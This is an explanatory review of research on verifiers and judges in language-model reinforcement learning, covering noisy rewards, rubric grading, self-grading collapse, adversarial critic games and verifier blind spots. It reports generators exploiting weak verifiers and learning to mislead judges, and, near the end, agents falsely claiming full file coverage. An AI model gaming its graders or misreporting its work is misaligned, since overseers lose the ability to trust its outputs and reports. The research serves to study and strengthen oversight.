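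Wrong answer keys fall between random and exploitable errors because they are persistent, but each one rewards a different wrong answer to a different question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most combinations of model and subject stayed close to their results with clean labels. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of labels wrong, whereas Llama models deteriorated at 50% and above.

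Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The review includes 46 studies that trained a generator, and 44 of them used a Qwen model, so the field may be overestimating how well training tolerates noise.

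Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier led to a best score of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the verifier gave kept rising. Each result comes from one run, but the second looks much more like the generator exploiting the verifier than like the effect of random verifier errors.

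### Natural errors in a test suite

Researchers planted the errors in most of these experiments. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false acceptances that were already present in MBPP's tests. The tests always accept the same wrong programs, so the errors don't average out. The verifier is a test suite, not a learned model, but Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

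Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Zhang rewarded one group of models using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using an extended set of about 105 per problem. On new problems, the models trained on the extended tests did only 0.20 percentage points better. The 95% upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a negligible difference. The bounds for two other small models were also within this limit.

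The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests and found that about 48% were wrong, while many of the others failed because of faults in the extended tests. Rewarding the incorrect programs did not measurably harm the model.

One reason may be that correct programs also pass the original tests, so a wrong program earned no more reward than a correct one. In the replicator model, the ratio between two behaviours with equal rewards stays constant. This fits Zhang's observation that the share of false acceptances was flat from the first steps and did not grow when training ran twice as long. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. They looked like honest attempts with a different bug in each problem, so a generator could learn little from one problem that would earn reward on others.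 Sampling 16 programs per problem before training predicted fairly well which problems would have false acceptances. The null result applies to short programs and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find an exploit that works across many problems.

### When the verifier marks a rubric

Medical and scientific questions often have no single right answer. Developers can write a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a verifier decide whether the response meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses against the same rubrics,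 but its marks were not used in training.

Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the strong verifier on 92% of both. To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

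| Verifier and field | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

These rates can rise even if the number of false credits doesn't. If 39 of 100 new credits are false, and real progress then slows until only 21 new credits are genuine, the same 39 false credits make the rate 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe training as producing more errors of the same kinds, so slower progress is probably not the whole explanation. Training with the weak verifier also eventually made the generator worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong verifier it kept improving to the end.

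Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many, which gave the generator more errors to exploit. Both credited responses that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or discussed roughly the right topic without making the required claim.

In the same experiments, the generator's own probabilities helped indicate when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the generator the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the generator learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak verifier's reward never indicated when to stop. The proof by Moya and colleagues shows that such a signal can't be guaranteed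 to work, but the probabilities of a generator that understands the rubric may still help indicate whether a response meets it.

Even a verifier that applies a rubric accurately misses whatever the rubric leaves out. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

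The probable cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% penalized false or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this link is a correlation. They also ran only one training seed per setting and used models, not people, for the overall comparison. Even so, a rubric that lists the facts a good answer should mention can't also list every false statement a model might add.

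### Judges that reason before scoring

A panel of strong models is a useful reference only if the generator hasn't learned to fool it too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how a generator can learn to do this. They used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges scored immediately, while others learned from the reference judge's reasoning to reason at length first. They then trained three generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges.

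Generators trained against the immediate-score judges earned almost the maximum reward, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. The scores fell with judges of every size up to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed the fall. A KL penalty did not prevent it. When generators were trained against the reasoning judges, their scores from the reference judge kept rising, and rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

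The researchers then read more than 100 responses from a generator based on Llama-3.1-8B. It had learned to mislead the judge, and none of the responses did what the user asked. The generator's responses also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. The generators based on Qwen models did less well on that benchmark.

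The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 14-billion-parameter immediate-score judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A reasoning judge of the same size that had not learned from the reference judge's reasoning scored 85.1, but the reference judge gave low scores to generators trained against it. Copying the reference judge's reasoning probably also copied some of its blind spots, so a generator that fooled the small judge could also fool the reference judge.

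### Process reward models

Scoring every step doesn't remove the problem. Researchers have shown that text crafted to fool language-model judges and process reward models can make both give high scores to worthless answers. Ordinary training can also exploit process reward models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of the reward a generator had gained disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording rather than better logic. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model scored its complete answers.

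One process reward model withstood attacks with crafted text but still failed during reinforcement learning, so resistance to such attacks doesn't guarantee that a verifier will hold up in training. The second experiment avoided the collapse by using the answer key as the main reward and the process reward model only when every sampled answer to a question was wrong. A false acceptance could then determine which wrong answer scored highest, but it could not make a wrong answer outscore a correct one.

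## Training the verifier and the generator together

If a generator learns to fool a fixed verifier, developers can retrain the verifier on the generator's new outputs. They can keep the verifier as a separate model and update it as the generator changes, or use one model in both roles, so that every update to the generator also changes the verifier. Either way, a person or some other source has to label which of the new outputs are correct.

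The replicator example, whose figures are again invented, shows why the source of those labels matters. The exploitable error makes up 3% of outputs at time 5 and 13% at time 20, so a batch of 32 outputs with trusted labels would contain about one example of the error at time 5 and four at time 20. Suppose the verifier learns from them to accept the error only half the time, while still accepting correct answers 90% of the time. Correct answers then gain on the error at a rate of 0.4 instead of losing to it at a rate of 0.1. But if the old verifier supplies the labels, it marks every example of the error as correct, so retraining changes nothing.

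### A frozen scorer and a retrained one

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) compares a frozen scorer with a retrained one. The generator is a small model of 105 million parameters that starts from random noise, refines a numerical representation of the whole answer over 64 steps, and turns it into text only at the end. A program then checks the text. Because the program can't judge an unfinished answer, Han, Hu and Liu trained a scorer to predict from the unfinished answer whether the program would accept the final one. Training then adjusts the generator's weights to raise the predicted chance of acceptance.

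The paper calls this scorer a critic, but only in the reinforcement-learning sense, and it doesn't write critiques.

The comparison used Game24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers. The generator solved 44.0% of held-out puzzles before reinforcement learning. Both runs began with the same scorer. When it ranked several attempts at the same puzzle on a fixed test, its first choice was right 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random choice.

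| Scorer during training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Refitted after every generator update | 58.2% | 57.5% |

In the frozen run, the scorer's log-odds of success for the training batch rose from about 3 at iteration 250 to over 80 at iteration 1,500, while the batch's true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Log-odds of 3 correspond to a probability of about 95%, so the scorer was already overconfident at iteration 250. Log-odds of 80 correspond to a failure probability of less than one in 10³⁴.

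In the other run, the generator attempted 32 new puzzles after each update, the program marked the answers, and the team refitted the last few layers of the scorer to recent results. Refitting kept the scorer's predictions in a realistic range and took 48,000 program verdicts over 1,500 iterations. More pre-training data for the frozen scorer did not prevent the collapse. Refitting alone wasn't sufficient either, because three refitted scorers with poorer inputs or starting weights still left the generator at 4% to 13%.

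The frozen run is a harsher test than most verifiers face. The generator's updates followed the scorer's gradient, which shows exactly how to change an answer to raise its score. GRPO uses only the scores of answers the generator samples, so a collapse would probably take longer. Refitting had an advantage that most verifiers lack, because an exact program could label every new answer.

### When one model grades itself

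Using one model as both generator and verifier avoids running a second model. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Soft-SVeRL* with Command R7B, Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model first split each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. Command R7B then wrote answers and graded them against the checklist, and its reward depended on how many requirements it marked as met. The researchers tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word.

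Let ρ(x, y) be the average mark that the model gives to answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability that it writes that answer. If both depend on the same weights, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts (a standard derivation, not taken from the paper):

∇E[ρ(x, y)] = E[ρ(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)] + E[∇ρ(x, y)]

The first part of the gradient makes answers with high marks more probable. The second part raises the marks of answers the model already writes, and it would be zero if the verifier were a separate, fixed model. Some training code treats the marks as plain numbers, so it follows only the first part. Even then, each update changes the weights that produce the marks, and nothing in the reward counteracts a drift towards higher marks.

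Suppose that 60% of requirements are met, and that the model approves 90% of the met ones and 20% of the unmet ones. The average mark is then 0.62. Meeting 70% of the requirements would raise it to 0.69, while approving every requirement would raise it to 1.

Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps while the measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". Once the model approves everything, all answers to a prompt receive the same reward, which would stop learning but not reverse it. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the reward favoured worse answers before it became uniform, perhaps because the model is most lenient towards the kinds of answer it writes most easily.

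Another experiment helps separate the effect of self-grading from that of shared weights. When a frozen copy of the original model did the grading, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. The model's own judgement was too poor to improve accuracy, but it didn't reduce accuracy while the grader stayed fixed.

Dash and colleagues stabilised the shared model in three ways:

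- The model marks each requirement several times, which reduces chance errors.
- It also trains as a verifier, on a fixed set of examples with known labels and on recent answers labelled by its own votes. With eight votes, six or more approvals make a positive label, and three or fewer make a negative one.
- A penalty discourages approvals within any answer that fails at least one requirement according to the votes.

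The full objective is

J = J_gen + λ_v · J_ver − λ_p · J_yes

where J_gen is the reward for answers, J_ver is the reward for matching the verifier labels, and J_yes is the rate of approval that the penalty targets. A strong penalty held the model back, probably because it also suppressed correct approvals. With λ_p at 0.5, accuracy reached 74.8%, and with 0.1 it reached 75.6%. Adding recent answers to the verifier's training data brought it to 76.3%, and raising the number of votes from three to eight brought it to 77.0%. Differences of less than a point on 541 prompts are too small to rank these refinements with confidence.

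These runs lasted only 100 steps, whereas the collapse happened over 400, so they don't show that the safeguards hold up in longer training. The penalty applies only to answers in which the model has marked some requirement as failed, so a model that approved everything would escape it. Such a model's own votes would also label every recent answer as positive, leaving only the examples with known labels to train it against approving everything.

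Separate verifiers did much better, even though they weren't retrained. After 200 steps, accuracy was 82.4% with a 20-billion-parameter verifier and 84.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training on the program's own checks gave 87.2%. A stronger fixed verifier therefore worked better here than a weak one that changed with the generator, at least over a few hundred steps.

### Training a critic against hidden errors

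A separate checking model can be retrained on errors that another model writes specifically to deceive it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B in this way, one as an adversary that hides errors in single steps of maths solutions and one as a critic that looks for them. The adversary exists only to train the critic, and nobody would deploy it to solve problems. A round of the game works as follows:

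1. A third model, the solver, writes a correct solution, and the system picks one of its steps.
2. The adversary rewrites that step to include an error.
3. The solver completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The alteration counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.
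4. The critic analyses the altered step and gives a verdict. The critic earns 1 and the adversary −1 if the critic catches the error, and the rewards are reversed if it doesn't.

The solver's success rate, measured against an answer key, therefore determines whether the step was wrong. The critic also sees unaltered steps and earns −1 for flagging one, the same penalty as for missing an error. Without those steps, a critic that flagged every step would win every round. With these rewards, the critic's best strategy is to flag a step whenever it estimates that an error is more likely than not.

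On ProcessBench, with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, the critic's average accuracy rose from 70.8% before the game to 76.8% after one round of training and 77.7% after two. Separate results for correct and wrong steps are available on two other human-labeled sets: PRM800K, which contains the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and DeltaBench, which contains much longer chains of reasoning.

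| Training | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| One round | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| Two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On DeltaBench, the average of the two rates rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but only because the critic accepted more correct steps. It caught fewer errors than before the game. The game used short solutions, so the adversary may never have written the kinds of error that occur in long ones.

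Even with its final PRM800K results, the critic would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If 50 of 1,000 steps were wrong, it would catch about 38 and also flag about 239 correct steps, so only 14% of its flags would be right. Chen and colleagues used the critic to make a solver rewrite flagged steps, so a false alarm uses extra computing time and could lead the solver to spoil a correct step. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems still rose from 78.0% to 83.0%.

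The adversary and critic also have to be reasonably evenly matched. After one round, the adversary beat the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and a critic trained on data from those contests fell to 72.0% on ProcessBench. Chen and colleagues instead matched the new adversary against the original critic, which it beat 32.5% of the time, and training on the resulting data produced the 77.7% score. Simply alternating updates could therefore make the critic worse, because a critic that wins nearly every contest gets few examples of its own mistakes.

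### A referee that compares steps with a reference

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) also uses an adversary that corrupts steps of correct maths solutions, and a process reward model that judges each step. Both are based on Llama-3.1-8B. Instead of the solver, an algorithm that takes less compute decides whether a step is really wrong. It compares the step with a reference solution, using the similarity of the text, the numbers and nouns it contains, and the order of its operations.

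The process reward model receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, so flagging a correct step and missing an error again carry the same penalty. Half of the steps it is trained on are correct. The others come from current and earlier versions of the adversary, which helps the model keep detecting the kinds of errors that earlier versions introduced. The adversary receives 1 for an error that the model misses, 0 for one that the model catches and −1 for failing to introduce an error.

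Juneja and colleagues prove that a suitably regularised version of this game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither model could gain by changing only its own behaviour. They don't claim that training reaches it. Even at equilibrium, the verifier might be inaccurate, because both models might be limited by their size or by a faulty referee.

The paper measures the benefit by the accuracy of larger solvers, which could resample a step that the process reward model rejected. It reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the best competing process reward model, and 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. But some of the published averages can't be right. For Gemma-3-27B, the averages for the two methods differ by 12.6 points, although the scores differ by at most 6.4 points on any one benchmark. Simple averages recalculated from the individual scores show smaller gains, of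 1.8 to 2.9 points across the four solvers.

### A critic that makes one accusation

Both of those games improve the checking model. *RLAC* (2025) uses a game to improve the generator, on tasks with too many requirements to check them all. An answer counts as fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so its quality depends on the worst one:

min over c of R(s, a, c)

The critic looks for a requirement that the generator's answer fails to meet. In a biography, it might point to a date that looks wrong, and in programming, it might give an input on which the code should fail. An outside validator checks only that claim. If the claim is right, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0, and the rewards are reversed if it is wrong.

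When the critic flags a correct claim as false, it loses its reward and the generator receives full reward, even if another part of the answer is wrong. Biographies from the best trained model contained about 27 claims on average, three of them false. A critic choosing at random would therefore pick a false claim only 11% of the time, and flawed biographies would usually earn full reward. The critic has to improve as errors become rarer, and *RLAC* reports that a critic trained alongside the generator worked better than a fixed one.

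*RLAC* raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7%, but it made 438,949 calls to the validator, compared with 76,800 for *RLAC*. Biographies from *RLAC* had slightly fewer correct facts on average than those from the other method (24.3 against 25.1), and also fewer false ones (3.0 against 3.8). The measure doesn't penalise omissions, and neither does a critic that can only challenge what the biography claims. The validator that checked the critic's accusations also produced the test scores, so some of the gain over the untrained model may reflect the validator's errors. The test set covered only 50 people.

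In programming, the validator ran tests that the critic proposed. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained through this game averaged 53.2 and 56.6. Both scores were higher than those from two earlier training methods, although the game used only 9% as much training data.

### Gaming the referee

These games still leave something to exploit. In the two maths games, the adversary earns its reward when the referee calls a step wrong and the checking model calls it right. That happens when the checking model misses an error, but also when the step is sound and the referee is mistaken. In *SPC*, the adversary could write a valid but confusing step from which the solver never recovers. Juneja and colleagues' adversary could reword a step correctly in a way that the comparison with the reference rejects. In both cases the checking model is penalised for a correct verdict, and it learns to reject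 sound work. In *RLAC* the critic itself has the incentive, since it would be rewarded for challenging a true claim that Wikipedia, the validator's source for biographies, doesn't support. (These exploits are inferences from the rewards, not results that the papers report.)

The solver in *SPC* can also cause an incorrect step to be labeled "correct". In the fraction problem, the last line, "So x = 14", doesn't follow from the line before it, but a solver that continues from there will give the right answer every time, so its success rate would support the label "correct". A critic trained on such labels could learn to miss errors that cancel out.

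So none of these schemes can do without outside information, although they need different kinds:

| Scheme | Outside information used in training |
|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' refitted scorer | A program's verdicts on new answers after every update |
| *Soft-SVeRL* | A fixed set of labelled examples, and checklists from a larger model |
| *SPC* | Human step labels to prepare both models, then answer keys |
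| Juneja and colleagues' game | A reference solution to every training problem |
| *RLAC* | Wikipedia for biographies, and a tool that runs tests for code |

*Soft-SVeRL* is the only one whose outside labels don't cover new outputs. Its labelled examples can reinforce what the model has learned about when a requirement is met, but they can't expose a kind of error that first appears later in training. A team training a generator to write original proofs would have no program, answer key or reference solution to check new proofs against, so it would need experts to label a sample of them throughout training. The later proofs are the hardest to grade and the most likely to contain errors unlike any in the verifier's training data. Shao and colleagues alternated between improving DeepSeek's generator and its verifier, and in the later rounds they replaced the mathematicians' labels with automatic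 ones.

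## Finding what a verifier or critic leaves unchecked

New labels can correct how a verifier judges what it examines, but they don't make it examine anything else. The person labeling may have the same gap. For example, a clinician who grades an AI-written note without hearing the consultation can't know that a symptom is missing from it. Gaps in coverage have at least five causes, and each needs its own experiment.

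| Cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Missing content | Delete a required fact from a sound output and compare the verdicts on the two versions |
| Defective reference | Remove entries from the reference and compare the verdicts with and without it |
| Unchecked premise | Misstate the problem and see whether any check rejects the solution |
| Shared error | Have several models judge each other's wrong answers and their own, with the authors hidden |
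| Unread material | Compare the claims in a review with the log of what the model opened |

### Missing content

AI scribes draft clinical notes from consultations, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these checks catch missing information. They took notes that matched their transcripts and made 500 copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed its checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

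The team wrote four prompts for one GPT-family model. Two asked only whether the transcript supported the note, and the other two also asked whether anything important was missing. Each prompt ran either once per note or eight times with the answers combined, giving eight set-ups. The main measure was how often the model scored a flawed copy below the sound original, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%. Results ranged from 79% to 94% on added or altered facts, but only from 50% to 63% on omissions.

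A deployed verifier has no sound original to compare a note with. When the model judged one note at a time, the best of its scoring prompts, run eight times, flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of sound notes. The yes-or-no prompt that asked about missing information flagged over 40% of notes with an omission but also 32% of sound notes, whether run once or eight times.

Fox and colleagues call this omission blindness. The model can check a false statement against the transcript, but when the note omits something, there is no statement to check. They address this by turning each possible omission into a specific question. The model lists the facts the transcript establishes, then checks whether each appears in the note.

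| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring prompt | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listing and checking in separate calls | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the one-call method misses nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both methods also failed when the note repeated the deleted fact under another heading. The list has to be selective. A cruder version with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of sound notes, because no real note contains them all. A prompt that scored several general qualities did only slightly better than chance on omissions, at 57%.

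The test settings may partly explain why the checkers missed omissions. None of the eight set-ups allowed reasoning, whereas the one-call method used it at length. When a Gemini model was allowed to reason in one of these set-ups, it flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and under 4% of sound notes. It was still much better at detecting added or altered facts. The team also chose the flagging rules for its two list-based methods after seeing the results, and its lead author works for a company that runs this kind of checking model.

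People can also have trouble spotting omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, so the omissions raised the rate by only 24 percentage points. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, had the same weakness when they checked the explanations. Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered explanations that six such models wrote.

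Fox and colleagues cite a study with a contrary result, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, about the same share as for other errors. One possible reason for the difference is that physicians already know what such a message should contain and can check the draft against that knowledge.

Dividing both sides of x² = 5x by x gives x = 5 but loses the solution x = 0. A verifier that only substitutes 5 into the equation will confirm the answer without detecting the missing solution. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the completeness blind spot. Substitution and sampling can confirm proposed solutions, but not that the list is complete. To check completeness, the verifier needs a method that finds every solution, such as factoring the equation into x(x − 5) = 0.

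### Defective references

Checking against a reference works only if the reference is complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. Newer RFCs sometimes replace older ones, and the publisher records the replacements. An answer can therefore quote an RFC accurately and still be wrong because that RFC is out of date.

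The team chose 48 replacements and wrote an answer for each that wrongly cited the old document. It also wrote three kinds of sound answer:

- An answer that cites the new document.
- An answer that cites the old document for a date before its replacement.
- An answer that cites a different old document, which a newer one has updated but not replaced.

The verifier saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that stated the replacement. In some runs it also saw a line from the record giving the cited document's status. The team then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so the line listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each verifier caught.

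| Verifier | Texts only | Incomplete record | Same record, labelled as unverified | Same record, with a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four verifiers again caught fewer faults when the team deleted a different random half. Gemini caught 25 of the 48 faults with the incomplete record, only one more than a simple lookup in the same record would have caught. Changing the line from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" raised Gemini's catches from 1 to only 6.

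Gemini passed the outdated citation without comment in 23 of the 24 cases. Shah and colleagues then let the verifiers report a conflict between the record and the texts, and Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases. The original reply format had therefore hidden some conflicts that Gemini could detect. The other three verifiers reported a conflict at most three times each.

Warning the verifiers also brought back false alarms. When the record was presented as reliable, GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 48 documents that a newer document had merely updated. With the warning, it flagged 8, the same number as with no record. The warning seems to have made it ignore the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

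These counts also indicate how complete a record must be before it increases the number of faults caught. (The calculations in this paragraph and the next are not from the paper.) Gemini caught every fault that the record listed, 1 in 24 of those it didn't list, and 43 of 48 from the texts alone. If a share g of the replacements is missing, the record reduces Gemini's catches when

(1 − g) + g/24 < 43/48

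which happens when g is above about 11%. The same calculation gives about 7% for GPT-5.5, 34% for Gemma and 37% for Claude. These thresholds leave out the record's other benefit, which is fewer false alarms.

Developers could run the verifier both with and without the reference and send any disagreements to a person. For Gemini, the two runs would disagree on 32 of the 192 test answers, and 26 of those 32 contain a real fault. Both runs would miss only one of the 48 faults.

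References written by experts can have gaps as well. Fox and colleagues used models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with their transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. A verifier that used these notes as an answer key would therefore penalise some AI-written notes for being right.

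### Unchecked premises

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof with almost no risk of error, but it checks only whether the proof establishes the given formal statement. Yin points out that when a language model translates the original problem into that statement, the proof check does not confirm that the translation is accurate.

Suppose a model misreads the earlier fraction problem and makes the denominator 3 less than 7 times the numerator, instead of 7 less than 3 times. The equation becomes

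x/(7x − 3) = 2/5

and its solution is x = 2/3. A formal proof of this result would be valid, although the answer to the original problem is 14.

A misstatement can still lead to the right answer. If the model also adds the condition that x is a whole number, no value of x satisfies the premises. Any conclusion then follows from them, including x = 14. The proof assistant would accept the proof and the answer would match the key, even though the proof has nothing to do with the problem.

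The same gap can appear wherever a model determines what gets checked in its own work. In Yin's case studies, a verifier that had passed all 42 of its unit tests still failed in use because a language model gave it the wrong subproblems. In another failure, the verifier never received the final answer it was supposed to check. Yin's paper is mainly conceptual and doesn't establish how often models misstate theorems in practice.

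A team could measure this in its own system by starting with formal statements that experts have approved. It would swap two numbers in some statements, drop a condition from others and add an impossible condition to the rest, then count how many of the resulting proofs pass every check. Two routine checks would catch many of these errors:

- Find an example that satisfies all the premises. No whole number satisfies the second misstatement, so this check would expose it.
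- Ask somebody who hasn't seen the original problem to put the formal statement into plain words, then compare the two. The swapped 3 and 7 would show up here.

### Errors the verifier shares with the generator

A verifier can make the same mistake as the generator even when it has the right premises and all the evidence. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

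A high acceptance rate could mean only that a model is lenient with all models' answers. The team therefore had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written each one. This also separates leniency towards a model's own errors from differences in plausibility. If model A accepts 80% of its own wrong answers and 60% of model B's, A's errors may just be more convincing. That would be enough to explain the result if B also accepts more of A's errors than of its own, but not if B accepts more of its own.

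After adjusting for both factors, Jin and colleagues found that all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable ones from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers has odds of 1.5. For that model, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean accepting about 78% of its own comparable wrong answers, and 8.53 would mean about 93%.

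Since authorship was hidden, the models probably weren't protecting answers they knew to be theirs. They seem to have misread the images the same way twice. When they answered the question again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the error or made a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

Asking a narrower question helped a little. When the second answer differed from the first, the system turned the difference into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model answered this question without seeing either earlier answer, and its response decided whether the first answer stood. This overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell only from about 57% to 54%, calculated from the published figures. The method also can't help when the second answer repeats the first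 mistake.

A different problem arises when a model checks its work within a single response. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is the relative drop between the two:

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

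A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. This doesn't mean that the models missed 64.5% of errors. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28.4% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 64.5%.

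The models could correct the same errors elsewhere, so these failures don't come from a lack of knowledge. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data that contains almost no self-corrections. The data used to train reasoning models contains many more, so the 64.5% figure is probably a poor estimate for those models.

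Tsui also presented models with their own naturally occurring errors as if the user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is consistent with the results on medical images. A fresh context can remove the blind spot that comes from an error's position, but it won't supply knowledge the model lacks. For that, the verifier needs outside evidence or a second model that makes sufficiently different errors.

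### Unread material

A checking model with access to files can also skip some of them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review five collections of files, including a billing service's code and 240 mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every proprietary model in the study had room for all the files of any one collection in its context window.

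The team counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the reports on those incomplete reviews, the agents falsely claimed full coverage. They didn't mention the gap in another 27.5% and disclosed it in 19.6%.

Three reviews of the 240 proofs show the range:

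| Model | Proofs opened | What the model reported | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | That it had "cross-checked" the 240 files | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | That it had read all 240 in full | 0 of 3 |
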